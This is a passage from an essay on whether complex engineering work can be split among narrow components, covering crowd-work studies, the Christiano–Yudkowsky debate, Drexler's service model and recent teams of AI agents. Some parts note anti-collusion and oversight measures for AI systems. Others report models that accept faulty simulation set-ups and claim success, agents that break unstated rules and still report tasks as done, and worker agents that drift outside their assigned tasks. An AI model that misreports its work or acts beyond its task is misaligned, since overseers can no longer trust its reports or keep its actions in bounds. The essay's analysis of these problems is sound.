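Crowd-work researchers had already done better with small pieces. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where employers post short tasks, typically for one to ten cents each. In 2011 a team at Carnegie Mellon University presented CrowdForge, a system for getting Mechanical Turk workers to complete larger jobs. One worker splits up the job, for example by writing an outline. Others each do a small part, such as finding one fact for one section. Another worker then turns the facts for that section into a paragraph.

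The team used CrowdForge to produce five articles about New York City. Each took 36 small tasks on average and cost $3.26. For comparison, the team paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Other workers rated the articles out of five on facts, language, structure and how much they liked them. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the individual ones 3.75, while the Simple English Wikipedia article on the city scored 3.95. The group articles were also longer and more consistent in quality.

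This is a success for decomposition, though it covers only 13 articles. Part of the group's advantage may have come from the pay. Three dollars is little for researching and writing an article, so a person working alone has good reason to stop early, whereas 36 people who each work for a few minutes may put in more effort in total. The team couldn't get any individual to make a table comparing cars, even for more than the $3.70 it had paid a group to make one. This is better evidence of how much work people will do for the money than of what one person is able to do.

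A city guide is also easy to divide. The paragraph on history hardly depends on the one on getting there, so the software put the finished paragraphs one after another. The outline mattered more, and a bad one spoiled one of the five articles. In a follow-up test, the team gave each of 20 workers three outlines and asked for a single better one. Raters preferred the merged outlines to the originals in 61% of comparisons. The workers who merged outlines saw more of the problem than those who had written just one.

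The team then tried a harder task: turning a paper from the journal *Science*, about how social influence makes songs popular, into a news story. Two professional journalists helped the team design 31 kinds of subtask, which needed 262 contributions from workers and cost about $100. At first, the team gave workers the whole paper and asked for its most important finding, but this was too much for them. The team got better results with the abstract, in which the scientists had already picked out the main points.

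Experts rated the opening paragraphs from 1.25 to 6.25 out of seven, and the descriptions of the research from 1.8 to 4.4. A journalist was impressed that seven of the first ten openings contained the main news. None of the openings or descriptions mentioned another important result, that it was very hard to predict which songs would become popular. The scientist who led the study said many real reporters had missed it too, so the workers' narrow view may not be to blame.

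CrowdForge shows that people can make something fairly complex without any one of them doing much of it. The pieces still called for judgement, because a worker who turns five loose facts into a paragraph has to decide which ones belong together and what a reader will want to know. The researchers and journalists had also worked out the subtasks by trying several versions, with the whole story in mind.

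### Workers who could see a better plan

Splitting up work this way requires someone to settle on a plan before most of the work begins. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) examined what fixed plans do to complex work in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*. According to 1cademy's summary of the findings, *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), workers sometimes saw a better way to proceed but couldn't switch to it because the workflow had already fixed the steps. The workflow also encouraged them to think about their own step rather than the final product. Teams whose members had roles could talk to one another and change course together.

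These workers were intelligent enough to find a better plan, and some had enough context to see that they needed one, but they lacked the authority to act on it. The study is therefore more useful for judging initiative than Relay, whose players could do whatever they liked in their ten minutes. The workers' failure to improve the plan doesn't show that they lacked ideas, so making each worker more intelligent would not have fixed it.

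1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists the researchers' suggestions for repairing workflows without abandoning them. Workers could have a "panic button" to signal that a task needs redesigning, or send faulty work back to an earlier stage. Employers could explain the whole workflow to everyone and hire project managers to deal with problems. A designer could build any of these into a system of bounded components, but each gives workers back some of the context or discretion they lost under the workflow. A panic button helps only if the worker can tell that something is wrong.

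Bernstein's group found that its earlier online teams, which had a fixed structure, could improve an interface or build a quick prototype, but not design a whole product or make a game. Bernstein (2017) says in a set of slides that the group couldn't create a process structured enough for computers to help with these larger goals "without over-constraining it". The group then developed "flash organizations", online organisations that can change their structure as the work changes.

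Another crowd system, Mechanical Novel, gave workers more say over the whole of a short story while keeping their tasks small. Workers first reflected on the story and chose a broad goal for improving it, then broke that goal into small revisions and repeated the process. The stories were better than those from a workflow in which workers simply made one round of changes after another. So small tasks can serve a complex goal, at least in fiction, if the workers can keep changing the tasks.

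### Christiano's short steps and Yudkowsky's challenge

Ought cared about small steps partly because of a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for building powerful AI that stays safe. It starts with a person, or an AI trained to imitate a person working for a short time, who answers harder questions by passing pieces of them to many copies of an AI assistant. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the whole group, and its copies become the assistants in the next round. Christiano calls the delegation amplification and the training distillation. The steps are short partly because it is much easier to collect examples of what people do in ten minutes or a day than in ten years.

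The proposal can compete with other ways of building AI only if people can split up hard thinking without losing too much. In March 2018, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't see how they could. He imagined a huge number of workers who each live for one day and pass messages to one another, and called this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who knows no Chinese produces good Chinese answers by following written rules.

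Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks. Suppose each worker starts the day knowing only arithmetic and is clever enough to learn algebra by the end of it. To invent the technique, somebody has to understand calculus mathematically. Simple comparisons can explain some of the ideas, such as using acceleration to explain second derivatives, but Yudkowsky knew of none that would let someone without calculus use this method in a design. Each worker would run out of time before learning enough calculus, and notes couldn't help a successor who would need more than a day to understand them.

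Yudkowsky thought the group could still succeed in one way, by following rules that added up to an intelligent program, as Searle's clerk does, without understanding what the program was doing. But then the workers couldn't tell whether it was working for good or ill, so their good intentions would not make it safe. He thought Christiano needed workers who understood enough to keep the whole system honest, and doubted that people with so little time could.

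Christiano agreed that safe parts don't automatically make a safe whole. He argued that danger comes from particular kinds of optimization, meaning a search for whatever scores best on some measure. He wanted to start with weak agents that did no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat. He accepted that the plan would fail if the workers carried out a harmful search without realising it.

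Christiano thought that even a group of people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He took his disagreement with Yudkowsky to be about how far people can decompose thinking, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results, then running the experiment. He expected such a group to do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization.

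Relay and the argument trees are the kind of experiment Christiano had in mind, but they differ greatly from Yudkowsky's example. The relay players already knew how to program, and one person could solve most of the puzzles in about an hour. Nobody had to pass on a concept that takes longer than a turn to learn, so the players' difficulties don't show that Yudkowsky was right about calculus. A day is also 144 times as long as a ten-minute relay turn, so a group that fails with ten-minute turns might succeed with day-long ones.

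The tests do bear on how much extra time and money it takes to divide work this way. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make his approach uncompetitive. The 41-player chain took between about 5 and 20 times as long as the organisers expected one person to need, and still had no answer. But CrowdForge's articles cost about the same as the individual ones and were slightly better. The extra time and money seem to depend heavily on how much each worker has to know about everyone else's piece. An engineering project has many connections between pieces, and some are hard to find, as with the undocumented loads in Pratt & Whitney's engine.

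If the relay players had solved all 40 puzzles, they would have shown that short turns and good notes can replace one person's long acquaintance with a problem. That is most of what Christiano needs, because his components begin as imitations of people. It would have helped Drexler less, because a general agent would still have done every step, as on Apollo. Ought used people because the AI systems of 2019 could not yet do open-ended reasoning, and only later could researchers try running AI systems in very small steps.

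## What would an AI component need in order to take an engineer's place?

The operators at Oak Ridge and the volunteers in Ought's tests brought their general ability to work whether or not the job required it. Someone who builds an AI component must decide which abilities to give it, so the objection becomes a practical question about what the component needs. There are six requirements, and most can be met without general intelligence or initiative.

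A simple bracket shows what each one involves. Suppose the specification requires an L-shaped steel bracket with two arms, each 125 mm long and 25 mm wide. It must carry 200 newtons, the weight of about 20 kilograms, and weigh no more than 250 grams. The weight limit is invented, but the other figures come from a wall bracket that AI agents analysed in Wilke's *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (2026).

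| Requirement | For the bracket | General intelligence or initiative? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the subtask | Find a shape that is strong and light enough | Neither, for a part this simple |
| World knowledge | Read "carry 200 newtons" as the client meant it | Neither |
| Access to context | See what hangs on the arm and what surrounds it | Neither, if someone else selects the context |
| Detection of its own errors | Catch a wrong stress figure | Neither, where the limits are measurable |
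| Recognition of exceptions | Realise that the specification is incomplete or impossible | General intelligence for unfamiliar kinds, initiative for problems outside the task |
| A way to refer exceptions | Reach someone who can change the weight limit | Neither |

### Skill at the subtask

The bracket is most likely to bend at the corner, where the stress is 6*M*/(*bt*²). Here *b* is the arm's width, *t* is its thickness, and *M* is the bending moment, which measures how hard the load turns the arm about the corner. Wilke's agents assumed a steel that bends permanently at 200 megapascals (MPa), and a safety margin lowered the allowed stress to 133 MPa. If the load rests evenly along the arm, *M* is 200 × 125/2 = 12,500 newton-millimetres. A spreadsheet could have designed a bracket that passes under this load, with a plate 5 mm thick, a stress of 120 MPa and a total weight of about 245 grams.

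Designing complicated shapes takes more than a formula. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a tube of zigzag struts that a balloon expands inside an artery. The model could change about 1,650 values but had only 15 simulations, each taking about two hours. It reduced the strain in the stent's bends by 32%. Tosca, an industrial optimiser with no general ability, improved the same original design by about 10% and then made no further progress.

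Tosca did well when it started from a design that GPT-6 Astra had already improved, and a conventional optimiser was competitive on a smaller problem with only four adjustable values. General ability therefore seems to help most when a part has far more adjustable values than anyone can practically test. The evidence comes from one stent and one full run of the finished system, though the researchers also checked an earlier design from the same model in a more detailed simulation, where it kept most of its advantage over the original.

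The model had general ability, but its job was bounded. It had a fixed budget, could not operate the simulation software, and had to stop when the simulations ran out.

### Broad knowledge and a bounded task

The 5 mm bracket passed because the load rested evenly along the arm, but the specification gave only the load's size, not its position. If the whole load hangs from the tip, the bending moment doubles, the stress reaches 240 MPa, and the bracket bends permanently. An engineer who has seen people hang things from brackets would probably wonder which case the client had in mind.

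Drexler uses translation to argue that a component can have this kind of knowledge without performing a broader task. Google trained a single translation system on 12 language pairs, and researchers found that it represented sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever language they were in. The natural interpretation is that the system, which only translated, represented meaning largely independently of any language.

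Drexler adds that the training examples, the scoring and the limits on computing power kept the system on task without anyone having to define translation formally. He also doubts that developers should keep fields of knowledge strictly separate, because a module that translates texts on the history of chemistry benefits from knowledge of both chemistry and general history. In his view, the safety comes from what the system is trained and selected to do. The same broad understanding could be enormously dangerous in an autonomous corporation that maximised profit without constraint.

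I find this convincing about world knowledge. A bracket component can contain knowledge about shelves, screws and careless users and still only produce a drawing. But Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like translation. Bracket design differs because the specification doesn't show where the load will hang, while a text usually contains most of what a translator needs. A component can use its knowledge to detect that information may be missing, but it can't always work out what that information is.

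### Access to context

Wilke's agents show how much knowledge can accomplish without context. They had only a photograph of someone holding a bracket against a wall, from which they inferred the type of steel, the likely mounting and a load of 200 newtons, which is typical of household shelves. They could not know how the load would rest, so they calculated both cases and tried three assumptions about how firmly the wall held the bracket. The analysis took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar.

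A component can handle some gaps with little effort by calculating every plausible reading, and this takes no initiative if its instructions require it. But the agents also underestimated the arm's length and thickness by 17% each, which measuring with a ruler could have corrected. These two errors partly cancel: the agents calculated a stress of 480 MPa for the evenly loaded arm, and the true dimensions give 400 MPa. The real bracket fails at either stress.

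A component needs no intelligence to receive drawings of the neighbouring parts, but whoever chooses them must understand which ones it needs, as the officers at Oak Ridge found when they left out the fact about water. A component could search the project's files itself, but then it would have to judge what was relevant.

Safety may also be a reason to withhold context. To make it harder for AI systems to collude in deceiving people, Drexler suggests, among other measures, giving each system only the information relevant to its task, usually without knowledge of general circumstances. But Pratt & Whitney's engineers found missing interfaces partly because they knew about more than their own component, so a designer who restricts context for safety will probably miss more of these interfaces.

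### Detection of errors

A component can check many of its own errors with a narrow tool. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 engineering briefs, such as a frame for an off-road vehicle. They tested the designs with finite element analysis, which divides a part into small pieces to calculate how it responds to a load. None of 400 first attempts met every requirement. In the longest run, GPT-5.5 revised each design up to nine times after seeing the results, and nine of the 50 designs passed.

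One of these was a spacecraft panel that looked right but was far too heavy, at about 70 kilograms per square metre. GPT-5.5 reduced this to 4.2 after the check exposed the problem. In three other cases the physics was mostly right from the start, and the model only had to add labels or mass figures that the checking software needed. Stronger models have since come out, so the pass rates are probably out of date. The more lasting finding is that a program with no general ability caught a general model's mistakes.

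Large projects need such checks because small error rates add up, as they did in Ought's longer arguments. Suppose a project has 1,000 subtasks, each with a 0.1% chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole project has none is:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now add a check that catches 99% of errors. Each subtask has a 0.001% chance of an error that gets through, so the chance of none is:

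0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The check raises the chance of an error-free project from about 37% to about 99%. Even if the components were much less reliable, with a 1% error rate, the check would raise that chance from nearly zero to about 90%.

These figures depend on the check catching 99% of errors of every kind. A program that assumes an evenly spread load will approve the 5 mm bracket however many times it runs, because the mistake is in the assumption. Similarly, Starostina and colleagues had a person write the set-up for their simulations because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

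A second AI model may not help much if it shares the first one's misunderstanding. In Wilke's system, the agents that reviewed the work ran on the same model as those that did it, with different instructions. Wilke reports that this exposes errors a single agent would miss, but doesn't say how often. The agents were also too sure of their measurements. They gave each dimension a margin of 15% either way, but five of the true values fell outside it. So a component can catch a wrong calculation without general intelligence, but may need it to notice that the calculation addresses the wrong question.

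### Recognising an exception and referring it

Suppose the component learns that the load does hang from the tip. The plate must then be about 6.7 mm thick, so the bracket weighs about 330 grams. No plain steel bracket of these dimensions can meet both limits, and the component can recognise this exception by arithmetic alone.

A small model can also learn to recognise common gaps. In *Clarify Before You Draw*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 6,063 examples to train one to read descriptions of three-dimensional shapes and ask about missing or conflicting dimensions, such as the radius of an inner circle. It passed the corrected description to a second small model, which wrote the program that draws the shape. The pair's average geometric error was about 80% lower than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more general model from 2025, and 0.9% of their shapes were invalid, compared with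 4.8% of Claude's.

This suggests that noticing a gap can be a narrow skill if the gap is of a familiar kind. But the researchers made the gaps by altering complete descriptions, and assumed the user could answer any clear question correctly. The second model's training also accounts for part of the improvement.

The bracket's specification might be complete and consistent, and the bracket might meet every limit in it, but still block the only opening through which a mechanic can reach a valve. To recognise this problem, the AI component has to reason about what people will do around the bracket, which takes general intelligence if it hasn't been trained on such cases. It also has to look beyond its task, which takes initiative.

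A specification could tell the component to report such problems, but that wouldn't determine how far it should look. Segrè had to look well beyond his assignment to find the dissolved uranium at Oak Ridge.

Referring an exception is comparatively easy because it requires only a way to reach someone with the authority to act. At the end of each session, the stent model could list changes it would have made but couldn't. In early sessions, the researchers responded to its requests by expanding the set of values it could change. Wilke's system passes a problem to a person after five failed attempts to fix it. Drexler proposes that a component ask for advice when it expects people to care about a choice and is unsure whether they would approve. Every copy of the component could then learn from the answer, so people would have to answer fewer questions over time.

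### Do AI models ask when something is missing?

Early tests of whether a model can ask for missing information used short problems. QuestBench, from 2025, left exactly one fact out of a reasoning problem. An AI component doing engineering work has a harder task, because it may work for hours before a missing fact matters, and nobody tells it that anything is missing.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on longer tasks. They removed information from office, programming and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, and let the models question a simulated user. How often the models asked varied widely. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked in the programming tasks.

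Asking for missing information helped a lot on the tool-use tasks, which the researchers had chosen partly because leading models could solve them with full instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of them with full instructions in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% when information was missing and 78% when it could ask for that information. On the programming tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's score from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score on the original tasks.

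GPT-5.2 also asked unnecessary questions, with at least one in 38% of the attempts where it asked anything. How often a model asked depended partly on its instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when a note described the user as waiting to help and told the model not to guess. It asked 124 when the note described a busy executive and told the model to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. With the second note, its results improved less overall but more per question.

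Describing a detail vaguely could be worse than leaving it out. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led models to make a confident wrong guess, whereas omitting the detail entirely sometimes led them to detect that they needed clarification. The bracket's specification is vague in the same way, because a load of 200 newtons sounds like a complete description.

A larger and more recent test is less encouraging. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks with full, ambiguous or missing information, in 20,160 runs. It also varied the harness, the software that manages what a model sees and which tools it can use. When information was ambiguous or missing, models asked for clarification in only about 9% to 11% of runs with three of the four harnesses, and in about 27% with the fourth.

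The agents' success rate was 76.5% with full instructions but fell to between 19% and 28% when the context was unclear or missing. They also processed about 62% more text in those cases, probably because they were searching for the right data. When the researchers left out a restriction, such as a rule against opening certain files, the agents still completed 77.5% of the tasks, but every completed run broke at least one rule, so the success rate was zero.

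The zero partly reflects the test's design, because the researchers had supplied tools that broke the rules, and an agent can follow an unstated rule only by luck or by asking. The more useful finding is that the agents rarely asked. Huang and colleagues estimate that even if someone had fully answered every question the agents did ask, success with missing restrictions would have risen only to 3.2%. In the bracket example, someone would leave out the weight limit, and the agent would deliver a strong, heavy bracket and report that the job was done.

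Neither study gave the same tasks to people, so the results don't show how far the models fall short of engineers. They do show that how often a model asks questions depends partly on its setup. In AM-Bench, the rate varied more between harnesses than between models. In LHAW, replacing one short note about the user with another more than halved the number of questions. A designer can therefore make a component ask more often, but getting it to ask about the right things is harder.

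### Fifty gaps in a thousand subtasks

Suppose 50 of a project's 1,000 subtasks each have a gap in the specification. Human engineers settle 45 of these gaps on the spot, by asking a colleague or making a sensible guess, and the other five reach assembly. With AI components that never notice a gap, all 50 reach assembly, ten times as many, even if the components are as skilled as the engineers at everything in the specification.

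Now suppose the components flag 45 gaps and miss five. The project ends up with as few problems at assembly as the human one, but the integrator has to deal with the flags. If each takes four hours, that is 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks. The engineers spent time on gaps too, but they already knew the background and could share the work. The integrator has to learn the background of each subtask first.

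The flags are worthwhile if a gap that reaches assembly takes more than four hours to fix. In a large project it usually would, and Pratt & Whitney's missed interfaces took far longer. But if the components also raise a needless question on one in ten of the 950 sound subtasks, and each takes an hour to dismiss, the integrator has another 95 hours of work. Components that flagged only one gap in ten, which is roughly how often models asked with most of the AM-Bench harnesses, would miss 45 gaps.

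A defender of decomposition could find 180 hours quite acceptable. One person working for a few weeks would provide the general ability needed for 1,000 subtasks, and every other worker could be a bounded component. Whether this is realistic depends on the share of subtasks with gaps, which the example assumes to be 5%. The integrator would also still be a general agent, and if the project moved much faster than people can work, there would be pressure to automate that job too.

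### Can the integrator be split up as well?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo summarises his doubts about Drexler's model as a trade-off: powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. In the bracket example, a component that only applies the stress formula is about as safe as a spreadsheet, but the integrator has to fill every gap. A component that could read all the project's files, question other teams and change the neighbouring parts would need much less help, but it would also have many more ways to do harm.

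Ngo also expected services to merge. People use mostly the same mental faculties for every task, so if many services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to build one system that had them all and could learn new tasks quickly. This has partly come true. Wilke's system has nine agents, including one that builds the mesh for the simulation and one that writes the report, but all of them are Claude Opus 4.6 with different instructions and tools, so each has general ability even though its job is bounded. Whether that ability brings goals of its own is a separate question.

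Ngo's doubts apply most strongly to the integrator, which he calls an overseer. It would need a broad understanding of the world to combine services for new tasks, and it might have to work for a very long time to carry out and monitor a complex plan. If it also had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services as well, and Shah replied that he would make that argument. Shah added that a service can have broad understanding, giving translation as an example. He agreed that services with long-term goals would be dangerous, but thought people could still monitor which services the overseer used and limit the information each one received.

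Drexler's later essay *The Platform* supports Shah's view of planning. Writing a plan can be a bounded task even if the plan would take decades to carry out, because a system can write it and stop, and people will discard most of the plans they receive. The essay treats monitoring and improvement as a separate stage in which each improvement is a new design task, so Ngo's single long job would become a series of short ones.

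In a split integrator, one component might receive the question about the bracket's load and pass it to another that has the equipment layout, which would return the answer that the load hangs from the tip. A third would find that the bracket can't meet both limits and work out the alternatives: raising the weight limit to about 330 grams, using a steel that withstands 360 MPa before bending permanently, or shortening the arm to 69 mm. Drexler would have the system present such options with their costs and risks and let a person choose.

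Each step is a bounded task, so Shah's argument works here. But each alternative creates work elsewhere. A heavier bracket uses up weight allowance that another team may need, a different steel may be harder to weld, and a shorter arm means moving the equipment. This work adds new subtasks whose specifications can have gaps too.

A simple model shows when this process ends. Suppose it takes *k* subtasks to settle an exception, and a fraction *g* of all subtasks contain a gap that becomes a new exception. Each exception then leads to *kg* more on average. If *kg* is less than 1, an initial *N* exceptions lead to this many in total:

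*N*/(1 − *kg*)

If there are 45 flagged gaps, each exception takes five subtasks, and 5% of subtasks have gaps, then *kg* is 0.25 and the split integrator handles 60 exceptions in total, only a third more than it started with. If each exception takes 20 subtasks, *kg* is 1, and new exceptions arrive on average as fast as the components can settle them.

Splitting the integrator into smaller parts increases *k*, and unfamiliar work probably increases *g*. An engineer who settles a gap while designing keeps *k* close to 1, because the person who notices the problem also knows enough to fix it. A split integrator could therefore do well on another bracket and still get stuck on a first nanofactory. Engineers could estimate *kg* on an existing project by counting how many new questions each settled question raises on average.

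## Do teams of AI agents settle the question?

In 2026, teams of AI agents wrote a C compiler, a web browser and a database engine, and answered a question about the motion of fluids that had been open for about 90 years. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, where it takes an action, such as editing a file, receives the result and selects its next action. Each team divided a large job into smaller ones, and in some teams most agents had no information about the job as a whole.

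Nearly every member of these teams was a general model with a bounded assignment, which weakens what would otherwise be an excellent demonstration for defenders of decomposition. The agent that wrote one function of the database could also have translated a poem or planned a holiday. As with Apollo, it is unclear whether the agents needed their general ability to do the work or merely had it.

AI teams can still be better evidence than Apollo. NASA could not hire engineers who lacked general intelligence, but a developer can choose which model an agent runs on, what it knows and what it is allowed to do. Several developers have varied these things and published the results.

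### One model in many jobs

Developers mostly train a foundation model, a single large model that learns from a very broad range of data, and then adapt it to each job with a little further training or only with written instructions. Drexler's report appeared at the start of 2019, shortly before OpenAI introduced GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. It is easy to read as a forecast of a different approach, in which developers would train a new system for each task with as little computing power as the task allowed, so automation would spread gradually from the tasks that needed the least computing power to those that needed the most.

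They do this because it is cheaper. Suppose a separate system costs 10 units to train for each task, while a foundation model costs 500 units once and 1 unit to adapt to each task. For *n* tasks, the costs are 10*n* and 500 + *n*. Separate systems are cheaper for up to 55 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, they cost 10,000 units and the foundation model costs 1,500.

In Drexler's model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, but a foundation model has much of it before anyone assigns it a service. Foundation models also change the answer to Hanson's question about whether AI comes in big lumps. The tasks can be as small as before, but most of the cost of automating them now comes in one lump, from training the foundation model. Few companies can afford that, and those that can may automate many tasks in quick succession.

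Specialisation is still useful because a large general model costs more to run than a small one. A company that needs the same task done millions of times has good reason to train a model further on that task and then shrink it as far as quality allows. That may be a lot for translation but very little for running a company.

Drexler was right to expect many AI systems with separate jobs, but the typical worker now resembles an Apollo engineer more than a module in his design architecture. Workers built from the same foundation model may also share its faults, so one worker may miss errors when checking another's work.

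### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took decomposition about as far as it can go. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to produce a whole solution alone usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

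The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small general model. Each agent received the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position, which went to the next agent. The system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

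If each vote is right with probability *p*, the errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance of choosing the right move with a required lead of *k* votes is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of making a million moves in a row without a mistake. If a move must lead by three votes before it is chosen, the choice is wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9%. If the agent is right only 99% of the time, a lead of three gives a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives about 99%.

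The actual run was perfect, but a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting, so the errors were not entirely independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding the confused answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

This removes one worry about fine decomposition, that small errors must add up until a long project fails. Ought's judges, who accepted a sound step of an argument about 81% of the time, could in theory have reached 99.7% by voting until one answer led by four votes. But that again assumes independent errors. People who read the same misleading quotation will tend to make the same mistake, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

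The experiment has little bearing on generality, because moving a disk by a stated rule doesn't require any. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the whole puzzle. They also supplied the strategy and the division into moves, to test how well agents execute a plan separately from whether they can think of one. The agents were in much the same position as the women at Los Alamos who multiplied or cubed numbers on cards.

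In a preliminary extension, some agents split a multiplication of large numbers into simpler parts, and others voted on how to split it. The researchers call the results promising. But schoolbooks already explain how to break up a multiplication, so this too falls short of planning a project that nobody has done.

### When a team does worse than one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how dividing work among agents affects performance. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one, the agents had no contact; in another, they debated as equals; in a third, a coordinator directed them; and in the last, a coordinator directed them but they also had some direct contact with each other. The researchers kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same, so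 a team could not do better just by using more computation.

| Task | Single agent's success | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

A sixth set of tasks, which used a computer's command line, gave mixed results. Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

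The first and last rows differ because the work is structured differently. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator could then combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a wall looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the making to a third. Only the third had anything useful to do, and the messages between the agents used up the budget for thinking.

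A coordinator did reduce one kind of error. Single agents left out something already established about the task in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and teams whose members had no contact did so in 24.1%. With a coordinator to combine the findings, the rate fell to 8.3%.

The finding with the best statistical support is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with the turning point at a success rate of about 45%. This favours the critics who expected a unified agent to beat a collection of parts, because single agents pass that point on more tasks as models improve. A later preregistered test, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), concludes that for agents that work with users, anyone proposing a team bears the burden of proof.

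But Kim and colleagues used short tasks, with an average budget of 4,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A single agent could hold such a task in its memory but may lose track of a project that takes billions of tokens. They also used models from 2025 or earlier. Most importantly for the objection, every team member was a general model, so the study compares different ways of organising general agents, as the economic literature on firms does.

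### Sixteen agents stuck on one bug

Large software projects do exceed what one agent can hold in memory. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The work took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux for three types of processor.

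The team had no integrator. Each agent looked at the state of the project, picked what seemed the most obvious next problem and claimed it by writing a small text file, so that no other agent would take it. This worked as long as there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), which is in effect one giant task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

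Carlini solved this by dividing the problem in a new way. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was probably in that selection, so the agents could each look for different bugs in different files. Later the agents also had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, which is the kind of weak link that Simon's theory predicts.

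The agents did almost all the programming, but when they got stuck, a person divided the work so that they could continue. Carlini says he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because Claude would solve the wrong problem if the tests were not nearly perfect. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter checks.

Compilers are also a familiar kind of program. In a review quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Chris Lattner, who created several important compiler tools, judged the code to be more like a competent textbook implementation than an experimental one. The agents had no internet access, but their training had presumably covered a great deal about how compilers work, so the project is a weaker test of whether agents can invent something new than of whether they can build something well understood.

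### Workers that saw only their own task

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tried several ways to coordinate agents, and its engineer Wilson Lin described both the failures and the successes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The first design resembled Carlini's, with equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file. Lin reports that 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

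Cursor then separated planning from doing. A planner divides the goal into tasks and can appoint subplanners for parts of it. A worker carries out one task on its own copy of the code and never communicates with other workers. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the workers are "unaware of the larger system". Hundreds of them ran at a time for about a week and wrote most of a web browser, more than a million lines of code. The browser had flaws but mostly ran, and nobody had to intervene once the agents had started.

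Of the AI projects, this one most resembles Oak Ridge. Workers who could not see the whole project still did useful parts of it. Those parts required skilled programming, whereas the calutron operators only had to turn knobs. So a worker on this sort of project evidently doesn't need to know much about the rest of it.

But Cursor still let its workers use initiative, even though it withheld context from them. When a worker finished, it sent its planner a note describing what it had done and any concerns, unexpected findings and departures from the plan, so the planner could change course. If the worker had been a component that only delivered its output, the planner would have missed much of that information.

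The agents were worse at noticing what their instructions left out. When Lin's team asked for "spec implementation", agents spent time on features that few websites use. They neglected page-loading speed until the team added explicit instructions and time limits. The first version's structure could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. The initiative came from the human engineers, who rewrote the instructions between runs as they discovered these gaps.

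Workers also caused trouble by taking too much initiative. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, workers left their own tasks to fix unrelated problems, and many of them worked on the same one. The work went faster when the company tolerated a small, steady number of errors. Lin suggests that such a system would then need an agent to fix the remaining errors before each release.

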